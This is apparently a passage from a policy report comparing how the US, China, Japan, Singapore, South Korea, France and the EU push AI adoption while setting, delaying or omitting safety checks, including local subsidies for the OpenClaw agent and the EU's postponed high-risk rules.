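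Officials at every agency GAO interviewed found it hard to decide how to test AI, and none of the agencies had enough experts. OMB's advice is also not entirely consistent. Its procurement memo, the companion to M-25-21, tells agencies to keep the data for independent evaluations away from vendors, who could otherwise tune a system to pass. M-25-21 itself lets an agency without access to a model give the vendor its evaluation data and collect the results. This may be better than no test, but it is much easier for the vendor to game.

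All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to record lessons and share them through a GSA repository. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. In October, GSA went further by introducing an AI contract clause that agencies could use immediately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

### Human review after staff cuts

Several of the seven practices require enough people to watch the system, train its operators and hear appeals. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left too few staff and contractors. Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back, according to Will (2026) in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

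Rojas would let agents run on their own only with minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework, isolated networks and continuous monitoring. He also called for more regulation of AI. He was speaking about his own field, and nothing suggests that the Agriculture Department has dropped human review of benefit decisions. An official at Customs and Border Protection disagreed with him at the same event and wanted to keep people in the loop.

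His plan could comply with M-25-21 for some uses. OMB asks for oversight that suits the use and doesn't require a person to approve every step. It notes that an automatic safety mechanism may have to act before anyone can intervene. One example is an agent that blocks suspicious network connections, because mistakes are easy to reverse and delay is dangerous. But someone affected by a decision about their benefits should be able to get a timely human review where appropriate, and monitoring software cannot provide that.

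Cuts can also weaken human review without removing it. A hypothetical office that spends six minutes checking each of 10,000 AI-assisted decisions a month needs 1,000 hours, or about seven reviewers working 150 hours each. If cuts leave three reviewers, they have 2.7 minutes per case. The office can still truthfully report that a person reviews every decision, although the reviewer may no longer have time to open the file. It might do better to spend six minutes on each of 4,500 cases, if it can tell which ones are most likely to be wrong.

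The federal government has been losing the people who could make that judgement. Brookings found that federal job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, but that agencies posted only 160 for full-time roles between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. The workforce cuts of early 2025 fell heavily on recent recruits, who are easier to dismiss, and the government had hired many of its AI specialists in the previous year or so.

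Brookings also regards excessive caution as a problem. Technologists told its researchers that a risk-averse culture held back useful projects, and that White House orders under both Biden and Trump had given them cover to experiment. Nearly 60 per cent of the AI uses with known status were still in pilot or pre-deployment. An adoption order can therefore help an agency whose staff are afraid to experiment. But a shortage of skilled staff both slows useful projects and weakens the checks on them, and an order to move faster does not fix that shortage.

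## How does China combine adoption targets, local subsidies and safety rules?

In China, instructions to speed up AI adoption and to put safeguards in place come from different bodies at different levels of government, whereas in the United States a single order gave civilian agencies both. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets national goals, ministries and provinces turn them into projects, and city districts pay firms to take part. The cyberspace regulator, which shares responsibility for safety with several ministries, checks some of the AI services involved. How much a system is checked therefore depends heavily on who uses it and whether the public can access it.

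### What the 70 per cent refers to

The State Council released its "AI Plus" opinions on 26 August 2025, addressed to every provincial government and ministry. The State Council (2025) calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It does not say what these percentages are a share of.

Many readers assumed that the 70 per cent target referred to a share of people. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* reported a goal of 70 per cent of the population, or nearly a billion users, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* also described it as a share of people. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article for the official Science and Technology Daily, instead described 70 per cent adoption of AI applications in six priority areas: science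 and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The Chinese text is even less specific, referring to applications "such as" smart terminals and agents.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, asked a number of people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, what the target means. They gave him different answers, and most added that the wording is unclear, so the population reading is a guess. Sheehan concludes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that nobody could measure the target even if the wording were clear, and that such figures are "more gestural than actual". The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also found no guidance on measurement.

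The effect on safety depends heavily on whether the 70 per cent target counts smart terminals or only agents. The State Council's definition of smart terminals includes AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home devices and wearables. In an office where 72 of 100 workers carry an AI phone and 8 of them use an agent, penetration is 72 per cent if phones count and 8 per cent if only agents do. If devices count, China could get most of the way to the target as people replace old phones, which would give government evaluators little extra work. Reaching 70 per cent with agents would mean giving software permission to act in a very large number of workplaces.

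The nearest available statistic is the number of people who use generative AI, which the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) puts at 602 million at the end of 2025, or about 43 per cent of the population. But people who use generative AI are not necessarily using agents, so this figure does not measure progress towards the target either.

### From a national goal to local projects

Sheehan describes plans like this as "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and officials across the country respond with whatever they can offer, such as a subsidy, a pilot or a research centre. Those who do something visible can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. The target can have this effect without a precise definition, because officials respond to the signal. In November 2025, for example, Fujian province adopted the same 70 and 90 per cent figures for the same years,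 according to GMT8 Press' *Fujian* (2025).

In 2018 MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, added up the AI targets of 18 provinces and municipalities and found that the total was well above the national targets. Local governments may be more restrained this time because they have less money. Sheehan points out that land sales, which used to fund local budgets, have fallen, and he doubts that most places can afford the usual response. He expects richer areas such as Shenzhen to lead.

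Ministries set goals that are easier to count. The National Development and Reform Commission (2025), the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, published an energy plan with the National Energy Administration less than two weeks after the opinions came out. By 2027 they want at least five specialised models in deep use across power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas, as well as at least ten demonstration projects and 100 typical uses to explore. Local energy authorities and the relevant state firms "must" set up working arrangements and speed up adoption.

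Eight central bodies issued the manufacturing plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Its goals for 2027 include 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 500 typical uses and 1,000 model enterprises for others to copy. These bodies only "encourage" centrally owned state firms to go first, but the State Council or the Communist Party's central bodies appoint the heads of those firms, so the encouragement probably carries more weight than it would with a private company.

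The State Council also wants better systems for tolerating trial and error when people apply AI. Sheehan calls this kind of message "policy as permission", because it gives officials some political cover if an experiment fails. This could help where fear of blame blocks useful projects, but it could also reduce the share of the harm that an official expects to bear. In the earlier worked example, an official with no deadline tested only if they bore more than 37.5 per cent of the harm. If tolerance for failure cut their share from 50 to 30 per cent, they would skip the test.

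### The safety provisions in the same plans

In the security section of the AI Plus opinions, the State Council calls for preventing risks from opaque models, invented answers and biased algorithms. It also calls for building systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for improving the existing arrangements for security assessment and filing. The section sets no deadline or numerical goal and does not require adopters to test a system before using it.

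In manufacturing, the ministries plan to write standards for grading AI systems by risk and for evaluating them. They advise companies to try a model out in its actual production environment and, for uses on the production line, to track how often it misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. This is much closer to the test a factory needs than a general benchmark score. The ministries also encourage firms to check industrial models regularly for invented answers, accuracy and robustness, but the plan does not require these checks.

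The energy plan covers some of the most dangerous places to use AI, including grid dispatch and safety warnings at nuclear plants. It also proposes improving "one-button" startup and shutdown of nuclear equipment. Yet the planners ask local authorities and state firms only to "explore" a system of security governance and a platform for testing AI applications against standards. Ordinary nuclear and grid safety law still limits how operators can use AI, but it is unclear how well rules written for fixed equipment deal with a model whose behaviour can change after an update.

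The planners want 100 technical standards for AI in energy by 2027, which could help with assurance. But the areas they name are data governance, linking different kinds of computing hardware and designing typical uses, so it is hard to say how many of the standards will deal with safety. In May 2026 the energy administration and other agencies followed up with an action plan that again promises considerably better use of AI in the sector by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China to boost mutual empowerment of AI, energy* (2026).

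In all three plans, most of the numbers concern adoption, and the safety provisions are general commitments. This is less of a concern because Chinese planning documents usually set a direction, and regulators put the obligations in separate rules. The main rules for generative AI already existed.

### What filing checks

The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Filing means registering the service and handing over information about it. In practice, it was at first more like applying for a licence. According to Sheehan, the regulator more or less blocked wide releases for the first eight months of 2023 and then kept companies waiting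 for months. From 2024 it moved towards quicker registration.

By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. That is about 26 a month since the rules took effect in August 2023. China had released more than 1,500 large models by then, but one model can support several services and many models never reach the public, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how many broke the rules.

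The filing system gives the state real power over public chatbots, and buyers get a product that has been through at least one formal process. Few of the chatbots that US agencies bought for a dollar have been through one. But a filing covers a service, not each task a customer uses it for, and a tool that only a firm's own staff use can fall outside the measures. Sheehan traces the regulator's early strictness to worries about online speech and control of information. A completed filing is therefore better evidence that a chatbot avoids forbidden topics than that it can apply pension eligibility rules.

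### The guidelines for government models

On 10 October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, with the planning commission, gave government offices more specific instructions. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) suggest 13 uses, including answering the public's questions, predicting market risks and helping law enforcement staff handle cases. The guidelines also address several of the problems that appeared in the UAE and the United States.

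For general uses, such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should adopt only filed models that are already proven on the market. For specialised work, such as law enforcement and market forecasting, they may train their own. This makes sense because a general chatbot may know little about local enforcement procedure. But the requirement to choose a filed model then doesn't cover law enforcement, where a model's output could lead to someone being punished, so safety there depends more on pre-launch testing.

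The regulator says departments should test the whole AI application before launch, not only the model. They should check the algorithm, generated content, functions, configuration, connected data and any security vulnerabilities, then fix the problems they find. The AI must keep a "supportive" role. Where it serves the public or businesses, departments must strictly enforce content review through measures such as human checks, automatic filters or comparing several models' answers. Comparing answers costs little, but it works badly if the models make the same mistake.

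The guidelines cover model changes in less detail. Departments should update their models routinely and monitor accuracy in use, but they must do further assessments only "as needed". A busy office could decide that an update doesn't count as a launch and skip the full set of tests.

Governments at county level and below should, in principle, use the models and computing power of higher-level governments rather than build their own. The regulator's stated reasons include waste and the security risks of fragmented systems. The rule also saves evaluators' time by reducing the number of models they have to examine. Mainland China has roughly 2,800 county-level governments and 31 provincial-level ones, so there would be about 2,800 models if every county built one, but 31 if the counties in each province shared one. Evaluators would still need to check each county's application separately, because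 data and procedures differ between counties. A fault in a shared model also affects every county that relies on it.

The most unusual provision is a warning against "forced or ineffective usage". It is part of a wider campaign against "digital formalism", the practice of officials using technology to look busy. The central government wants rapid adoption, but it has told its own offices not to compel people to use AI for show. None of the UAE announcements or US orders contains such a direct warning. However, the promotion system rewards visible activity, which works against the warning. So does another clause, in which the regulator suggests that departments pay suppliers according to use, giving suppliers a reason to encourage more of it.

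The guidelines describe themselves as a "basic reference" for departments, and much of their force comes from other rules. The table sorts the main provisions by how binding they are and who can check them.

| Provision | Force | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment and filing for public services | Binding under the 2023 measures where they apply | The cyberspace regulator |
| No state secrets in unclassified models | Binding under existing secrecy rules | Secrecy authorities and the department |
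| Filed models for general uses | Guidance | The department; the regulator can compare its choice with the filing records |
| Testing before launch | Guidance | The department; the text names no outside evaluator |
| Content review for public services | Guidance | The department; users may notice some errors |
| Counties share higher-level models | Guidance, "in principle" | The province or city that runs the shared system |
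| No forced or ineffective usage | Guidance, backed by existing rules against formalism | Superiors, who may also want high usage |

Chinese departments find it hard to ignore guidance from a powerful regulator, so the second column understates the pressure to comply. The greater weakness, shown in the third column, is that the department that wants to launch a system also judges whether it passed the tests that matter most to its particular use. US agencies have the same conflict of interest, but they must publish inventories and some have inspectors general, which is how outsiders learned about the Veterans Affairs chatbots. The Chinese guidelines don't require departments to publish a list of uses or test results.

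### The rush to subsidise OpenClaw

In March 2026 a new kind of product, OpenClaw, tested this division of labour. It is an open-source AI agent that connects a large language model to messaging apps such as WeChat. A user types an instruction, and the agent can search for information, read documents, write code or send emails. People in China called using it "raising lobsters" because its logo is a red lobster.

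A Shenzhen city plan that took effect on 1 January aimed to create, by the end of 2027, more than ten communities for "one-person companies", businesses that a single founder runs with AI (Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026)). On 5 March the central government's annual work report called for faster use of AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

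Two days later Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei has its headquarters, published ten draft measures. The table lists the main offers in the district's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*.

| What the district would fund | Share of the cost | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or building an OpenClaw system for a firm | Up to 40 per cent of total project spending | 2 million yuan per firm a year |
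| Selected OpenClaw projects in manufacturing, government, business parks and health care | 30 per cent of actual spending | 1 million yuan |
| Other leading demonstration projects | Up to 50 per cent of actual spending | 4 million yuan |
| "Lobster boxes", storage devices with the agent ready to run | 30 per cent of the market price | None stated |
| Data services for OpenClaw work | 50 per cent | None stated |
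| Key code, add-on skills and robotics applications | Not stated | 2 million yuan |
| Shares in promising young one-person companies | Investment, not a grant | 10 million yuan |

The district also promised free installation through "lobster service zones", three months of free computing power for new arrivals in recognised one-person-company communities, and up to two months' free accommodation for founders. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) advertised the package as a way to start a business for nothing. That was true of the first few months but not of the larger projects. To collect the full 2 million yuan for its own system, a firm would have to spend 5 million and cover 3 million of that itself.

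Other places followed within days. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, counts six districts and zones that issued drafts in a single week. Wuxi's high-tech zone offered up to 5 million yuan for applications connected to manufacturing, and Hefei's offered up to 10 million. Changshu announced 13 measures, with up to 6 million yuan for selected one-person-company projects (GMT8 Press, *Changshu plans to support "one-person companies" with up to 6 million yuan*, 2026). On 10 March, Longhua, another Shenzhen district, proposed up to 20 million yuan for key projects in a draft policy on AI agents in general (Shenzhen Daily, *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry*, 2026).

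Longgang's ten measures do not make any payment conditional on a security check. A firm could claim the 40 per cent without showing which files its agent can open or whether anyone has tested if it can be tricked. A revised draft of the district's general AI measures does link money to a safety rule, offering up to 500,000 yuan for each model that completes national filing. Requiring filing for the agent payments would not have helped much, because filing covers the model behind the agent, while much of the danger comes from the permissions that the user grants. For example, an agent running on a filed model can still email a customer list to the wrong person.

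Longgang's subsidy is better for security testing than a flat bonus would be because it covers a share of total project spending. If officials count security tests as part of the project, the district pays up to 40 per cent of their cost. Free installation could also help, since a professional is less likely than a beginner to leave an agent open to the internet. Neither benefit is guaranteed, because the draft does not list eligible costs or set a standard for installers.

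### Warnings from the centre

Regulators and state media raised security problems with OpenClaw in the month before Longgang announced its subsidies, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*, so the district's officials had a chance to read about them first. Cheng notes that the National Vulnerability Database, a state register of software flaws, warned that badly configured installations carry serious cybersecurity risks. The headline of AASTOCKS's *SZ's Longgang District Offers Free 'OpenClaw Farming' w/ Max. RMB2M Subsidies* included both Longgang's offer and the industry ministry's warning.

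These warnings covered how people set up the agent but did not ban it. Government agencies and state-owned firms reportedly received stricter warnings not to install OpenClaw on work devices, according to China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom*. The consultancy adds that the central government had issued no unified policy on the agent and seemed to be tacitly allowing local experiments.

Some public bodies kept using agents under tighter controls. Shenzhen's Futian district gave front-line staff a digital assistant nicknamed "Government Lobster", which runs inside the government's external network and relies on its existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online. This fits the October guidelines, which encourage departments to explore agents but call for shared systems and strict protection of secrets. The security claim comes from people involved in the project, and a secure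 network doesn't stop an agent from making a mistake with a resident's application.

Longgang accepted public comments until 6 April. Its draft proposed that the measures last three years but left the starting date blank, so the district had time to add security conditions before paying out any money. Central support for agents continued after the scare. By July the industry ministry was both promoting agents and warning people about one of them. *China's digital push accelerates* (Li, 2026) reports that Han Xia, a senior official at the ministry, said that month that the agent industry was entering "a strategic window for large-scale application".

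### Did local competition outrun the safety checks?

One can read the episode as a planned experiment. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* describes AI Plus as following a long period of trials, and Chinese leaders have often let localities try a policy before deciding on a national one. On this view, the districts found out what businesses wanted, the security bodies identified the dangers, and the central government kept the agent off the computers where a leak would do the most damage. A national ban in February would have prevented some accidents, but officials would also have learned much less.

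This account works fairly well for state bodies, which had rules on secrecy and model choice before OpenClaw arrived and received a specific warning about it. It is less convincing for the private firms that the subsidies were meant to attract. A warning leaves the decision to the user, and a small firm's customers may not know that an agent is handling their data. An experiment also needs someone to record what went wrong. Longgang proposed awards for projects with good results, but it did not ask subsidised firms to report failures.

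The other reading is that districts were competing too hard to be careful. Cheng argues that districts used to compete for firms and jobs but have begun to compete over how many agents run locally and how much computing power those agents use. A count of running agents is as easy to inflate as the usage figures that companies collect. Competing on that count also puts a district at a disadvantage if it is the only one to impose a security condition.

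Suppose two districts compete for 100 start-ups, each worth 1 to the district that gets it. If both require a security check, they get 50 each. If one drops the check, it attracts 20 more start-ups but suffers 10 in local harm from insecure agents, so it ends up with 60 and its rival with 30. The rival then does better to drop its check too, since it gets back to 50 start-ups and loses 10 to harm. Both districts end up with 40, even if neither is reckless, when they could have had 50 each by keeping the check. A national minimum requirement would solve the problem, whereas districts could ignore a warning.

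The figures are invented, and real founders also care about customers, rent and where their friends live. Even so, six similar packages in a week are hard to explain as independent experiments. A well-designed trial would have varied the safety conditions to see which ones worked, or started with one district and waited for the results. On the available evidence, local governments promoted AI faster than safety checks were put in place for private users, while the central government's limits gave state bodies more protection.

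Supporting one-person companies made the gap worse, because the founder has no colleague to test the agent before relying on it. Longgang offered these companies computing power, housing and office space, but no independent evaluator.

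## What must businesses and other recipients do to get public money for AI?

Longgang's draft subsidy rules did not require a security check on the AI agents that firms installed. Several national programmes have longer rules, but these mostly require firms to prove facts about themselves, such as their size, spending and wages. The programmes largely leave the safety of the AI to other laws or to the buyer.

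### Japan checks wages and asks for a screenshot

Japan has subsidised software for small firms for years but added AI to the programme's name only with its latest budget, according to *『デジタル化・AI導入補助金2026』の概要* (2026), a summary by 中小企業庁, the agency for small businesses. A firm can receive the money without buying AI, because the official rules for the main track, *デジタル化・AI導入補助金2026 公募要領（通常枠）* (2026), also cover accounting packages and, as part of a bundle, word processors. The number of grants is therefore a poor measure of how much AI Japanese firms have adopted.

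The main track pays between ¥50,000 and ¥4.5 million, normally half the cost. Applicants must choose from software that vendors have registered in advance. They also have to:

- prove that the business exists and show its accounts and tax records;
- pay at least the regional minimum wage;
- declare a commitment to basic cybersecurity through a government agency's self-declaration scheme;
- plan to raise labour productivity by at least 3 per cent in the first year and by an average of 3 per cent a year over three years.

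Most firms asking for ¥1.5 million or more must also raise average pay by 3 per cent a year and keep their lowest wage at least ¥30 an hour above the regional minimum.

Labour productivity here means the sum of operating profit, staff costs and depreciation, divided by hours worked. This is a reasonable measure of whether software helps a business, but it can leave out harm to other people. For example, a hiring tool can save the personnel office time even if it rejects good applicants for a bad reason.

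Some eligible functions are sensitive, such as working out shoppers' age and sex from camera images, detecting stress among employees, analysing patients' faces to monitor their condition, and tracking the breathing of sleeping nursery children. Medical software must be able to exchange data in the health ministry's standard formats, but this product requirement does not cover accuracy. Applicants can earn extra points in 14 ways, for instance by choosing cloud software, buying a cybersecurity service or holding a certificate for supporting women's careers, but none of the 14 involves testing the software's output.

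A firm may not sign a contract before the award, so it could lose the subsidy if it pays for a pilot before then. After the award, it has about six months to buy the software, pay for it and start using it. It receives the subsidy only after sending in its invoices and a screenshot showing the product's name and user. Six months is enough for a basic test, and far longer than the Pentagon's 30 days. But a firm that tests the tool and decides not to launch it has already paid for it and gets nothing back from the state.

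The programme's secretariat, run by the printing company TOPPAN, can visit a firm without notice and ask to see the software in use. Inspectors mainly look for fraud, such as a vendor secretly refunding the firm's half of the price. If a hiring tool works and its invoice is genuine, they have no reason under these rules to check which applicants it rejects.

### The price of switching a tool off

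A firm that misses the minimum-wage target in the first year must return the whole subsidy. If it first misses the target in the second year, it returns two-thirds, or one-third if in the third year. There are exceptions for disasters and for firms whose business has barely grown.

The rules on stopping use of the software are more worrying. A firm that cancels the software or stops using it before its final report must withdraw from the programme, and may have to repay some or all of the money with an extra charge. A firm subject to the compulsory wage targets must repay everything. Under the March 2026 rules, cancelling one tool in a bundle counts as withdrawing altogether. The last reporting period ends in January 2031.

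Suppose a recruitment firm receives ¥2 million towards a ¥4 million bundle, and discovers in the second year that one tool unfairly marks down older applicants. Keeping the tool would cost the firm ¥500,000 in complaints and bad hires, and the applicants ¥3 million in lost earnings. Stopping would prevent this ¥3.5 million of harm, but it would cost the firm ¥2 million and save it only ¥500,000, so the firm has a strong financial reason to keep using the tool.

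Without the rule, firms could collect the money and abandon the software. But the secretariat has relaxed it for firms that apply as a group. Since May 2026, cancelling one of a group's several tools "may" count as withdrawal, where previously it always did. The change does not mention faulty products, but officials could use it to let a group drop one.

Insured clinics, care providers and schools are exempt from the wage targets, so they don't automatically have to repay all the money. This makes it cheaper for a care home to switch off a bad monitoring system, although the secretariat can still ask for money back.

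### Singapore's tax deduction and South Korea's vouchers

Singapore added AI to an existing tax scheme in its 2026 budget. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Annex C-1*, businesses can deduct 400 per cent of their qualifying AI spending from their taxable income in tax years 2027 and 2028, on up to S$50,000 of spending each year. A company that spends the full S$50,000 deducts S$200,000, which saves it S$34,000 at the standard 17 per cent corporate tax rate. An ordinary deduction would save S$8,500, so the extra benefit is S$25,500, about half of what the company spent.

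The scheme lets firms exchange other kinds of innovation spending for cash, but not AI spending. A firm with no taxable profit therefore gets no immediate help. A profitable firm still pays S$16,000 of the cost itself, which gives it some reason to avoid useless products.

The general conditions in IRAS's *Enterprise Innovation Scheme (EIS)*, a guide from Singapore's tax authority, require a claimant to operate in Singapore, to have incurred the cost in the relevant period, and to subtract any grant it received for the same purchase. The tax office can administer these conditions cheaply because it already handles returns and invoices, but its inspectors are badly placed to judge an AI system's error rate. For some other activities, the scheme also sets conditions on what happens after a purchase. For example, a business that buys intellectual property must keep it for a year or lose the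 extra tax benefit.

The budget also widened the range of AI products under the Productivity Solutions Grant, which helps firms buy pre-approved software and equipment. The government separately promised six months of free premium AI tools to Singaporeans who take selected AI courses. This training requirement applies to individuals and does not involve any check on what their employers later install.

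South Korea gives recipients vouchers to spend with selected suppliers. Small and mid-sized firms, medical institutions and small traders can receive up to 200 million won each under a programme running from May to late November 2026, according to DigitalToday, a technology news site. A larger scheme combines AI, cloud services and data in 20 projects worth about 1.3 billion won each, according to DigitalToday's *Fasoo AI selected as supplier for AX One-Stop Voucher program*. Kim Kyung-man, the science ministry's director general for AI policy, said the aim was to help companies "more easily adopt and use AI technology".

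The products sold under the voucher programme vary widely in risk. The security company AhnLab supplies five, including its antivirus software, which may make a clinic safer. A clinic that buys a tool for reading scans takes on a new kind of medical risk. Separate laws cover some of these risks. Diagnostic software can need approval as a medical device, and South Korea's AI framework law has imposed duties on high-impact AI since January 2026, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before fining anyone.

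### What a list of approved products verifies

France aims for all large companies, 80 per cent of small and mid-sized ones and half of very small ones to use AI by 2030, according to the OECD's *Osez l'IA*. When the government launched the plan in 2025, only 13 per cent of small and mid-sized firms had "really" adopted AI, according to its *Plan national Osez l'IA*. But *Les audacieux de l'IA* (2026), a white paper from the public investment bank Bpifrance and the private equity firm Siparex, puts the share of such firms that have started an AI project at 55 per cent, up from 15 per cent two years earlier. Some of the difference may be real growth, but starting a project is also easier than using AI seriously. Reported progress towards the 80 per cent target will depend heavily on which measure the government uses.

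In France, Bpifrance subsidises a diagnostic in which a consultant helps a firm find suitable uses for AI. On one published price list, a ten-day assignment cost €13,000 and the subsidy covered half. The subsidy paid only for the consultant's work, so a firm could learn that a project was a bad idea without losing a grant for software. Bpifrance also lends to firms with up to 49 staff for uses such as customer-service chatbots, according to Les-aides.fr's *Prêt Boost IA*. Borrowers must repay the loan whether or not the chatbot works, so they have more reason than grant recipients to choose carefully.

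To help firms choose products, the government published a catalogue of 88 suppliers in July 2026, which consultants can use in the subsidised diagnostics. The Direction générale des Entreprises' *Lancement d'un Appel à Manifestation d'Intérêt (AMI)*, the ministry's announcement of the selection, asked for "sovereign" products that suit smaller firms and can measurably raise productivity. The Direction générale des Entreprises' *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026) says that most of the products need no in-house expertise and presents this as a way to overcome obstacles to adoption. Many buyers will therefore have nobody able to test what they bought.

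The catalogue lists no safety criteria or test results. Each entry is a short description that reads like the supplier's advertising. One gives a claimed accuracy of up to 99 per cent without specifying the task. Another reads in full "Faisons avant tout ce qui nous plaît...!" ("Above all, let's do what we like!"). The catalogue includes a tool that evaluates job applicants' CVs and one that cuts the time for credit decisions about small firms from several hours to 30 seconds.

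A list like this can still be useful, because a bakery owner has no time to investigate dozens of software companies. An official who checks that a supplier exists and has a working product saves every buyer from doing the same. Singapore also spares firms part of this search by pre-approving products under its grant. But the buyer learns only that the product is eligible and its vendor has passed some screening, and still doesn't know whether the product will make few mistakes in the buyer's own business.

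Japan's 2023 guide for vendors, IT導入補助金事務局's *IT導入支援事業者登録の手引き*, allowed a registered company to advertise that the subsidy programme had accepted it. But it banned vendors from calling themselves "recommended" by the economy ministry.

Testing a whole list of suppliers' products would be slow but possible. Singapore's assurance pilot examined 17 applications in just under four months. At that pace, testing 88 suppliers with one product each would take about 20 months. Buyers could then share many of the results.

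### The EU's push for adoption

The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, published in October 2025, planned to draw about €1 billion from existing programmes. It asked organisations to adopt an "AI first" policy, which means considering AI, and weighing its risks, whenever they make strategic decisions. There is no single grant to apply for. Small firms can get the most direct help from the European Digital Innovation Hubs, publicly funded centres that the Commission is turning into "Experience Centres for AI".

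The hubs offer "test before invest", in which a firm can try a technology with expert help before buying it. This is the closest any of these programmes comes to paying for assurance. But a firm can receive other help without passing a test, and a trial may test whether the product is useful rather than whom it could harm. Firms usually get the services free or at a discount, and the hub must keep that help within EU limits on state aid. One common limit is €300,000 per company over three years.

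The EU has asked for more from researchers. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its research programme, have had to explain on the application form how technically robust any AI they use or develop is, and expert reviewers could consider the answer. This shows that a funding body can ask about the AI itself, although a written explanation is weaker evidence than a test.

The table compares the main terms.

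| | Singapore: tax deduction | Japan: main track | South Korea: AI voucher | France: diagnostic | EU: innovation hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 400 per cent deduction on up to S$50,000 a year | ¥50,000 to ¥4.5 million, usually half the cost | Up to 200 million won | Half of a €13,000 mission on one price list | Free or discounted services |
| What it pays for | Qualifying AI spending | Registered software, with or without AI | Products from selected suppliers | Advice on uses of AI | Trials, training and advice |
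| What the recipient must show | Business activity and spending | Accounts, productivity plan, proof of use and often higher wages | That it is an eligible kind of organisation | Mainly its age and size | Size and earlier state aid |
| Safety of the AI itself | Not among the general conditions | Not among the applicant's requirements | Separate AI and medical-device laws | No criterion named in the catalogue | Testing on offer, not compulsory |
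| Who checks | Tax authority | Secretariat, with outside experts and inspections | The state IT promotion agency | Bpifrance | The hub and its public funders |
| When the state recovers money | Wrong claims, under tax law | Missed wage targets, fraud, and sometimes stopping use | False claims, under public-finance law | Little to recover, since the firm pays a reduced fee | Unlawful state aid |

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

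Leaving safety checks out of a subsidy does less harm if another law requires them. In the EU, the AI Act does so for uses it labels high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring of individuals and decisions about public benefits. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, and show that the systems are accurate and can be overseen by people. Users must assign trained staff to monitor them, and public bodies must also assess their effects on people's rights.

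These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, six weeks after publishing its adoption strategy, the Commission proposed to postpone them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It first wanted to link the start to the availability of technical standards, with a final deadline in case they never arrived. The European Parliament and member states preferred fixed dates, which they agreed in May 2026:

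- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and machinery, a delay of 12 months.

The Commission's main reason was that the systems needed for compliance were not ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadlines, and many member states were late in appointing the authorities that supervise the rules and approve outside assessors. Without standards, a small supplier would have to guess what counts as accurate enough and might pay a consultant for incorrect advice. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause for similar reasons.

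This reason is stronger for some systems than for others. Most suppliers of stand-alone high-risk AI, including hiring tools, may assess their own products, so a shortage of outside assessors doesn't stop them. Standards are also voluntary. They give companies a recognised way to show that they comply, but a company can keep logs and appoint someone to oversee the system without them.

Civil society groups called the wider package a serious rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted that the delay in standards was a problem but worried about leaving people unprotected while AI spreads quickly. Companies that had prepared for the original date also had a complaint, since they had paid for compliance and their slower competitors had not.

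The most lasting effect comes from an older clause in the Act, which exempts high-risk systems from most of the duties if they are on the market before the duties start. The exemption lasts until a system's design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private firm's system could stay exempt for longer. If suppliers launch 100 high-risk systems a month, a 16-month delay adds 1,600 systems to the exempt group. Subsidies that speed up sales make that group larger. Frequent model updates may bring some systems under the rules, but it will often be debatable whether an update counts as a significant design change.

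The CV tool in France's catalogue is probably high-risk under the Act, whose list includes tools that evaluate candidates, although the supplier stresses that the recruiter makes the decision. The ministry published the catalogue on 30 July 2026, three days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. Under the new dates, the state can recommend the supplier to small firms for 16 months before those duties apply. Data protection and discrimination law still apply during that time, as do the Act's bans on the most dangerous uses. But a rejected applicant may find it harder to prove discrimination if the supplier has not had to document how the tool works.

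### A US condition that discourages state safety laws

On 11 December 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an executive order that tries to limit what he considers excessive state regulation of AI by putting a condition on federal funding. He directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, to make states that have them ineligible for part of a $42.45 billion broadband programme. The condition covers the money left over after states have paid for their internet connections, which federal officials estimate at roughly $20 billion. He also directed agencies to consider similar conditions for other grants.

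The order criticises a Colorado law by name. As passed in 2024, the law required companies that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to do impact assessments. A state could therefore lose broadband money for requiring the kind of check that the federal government requires of its own agencies.

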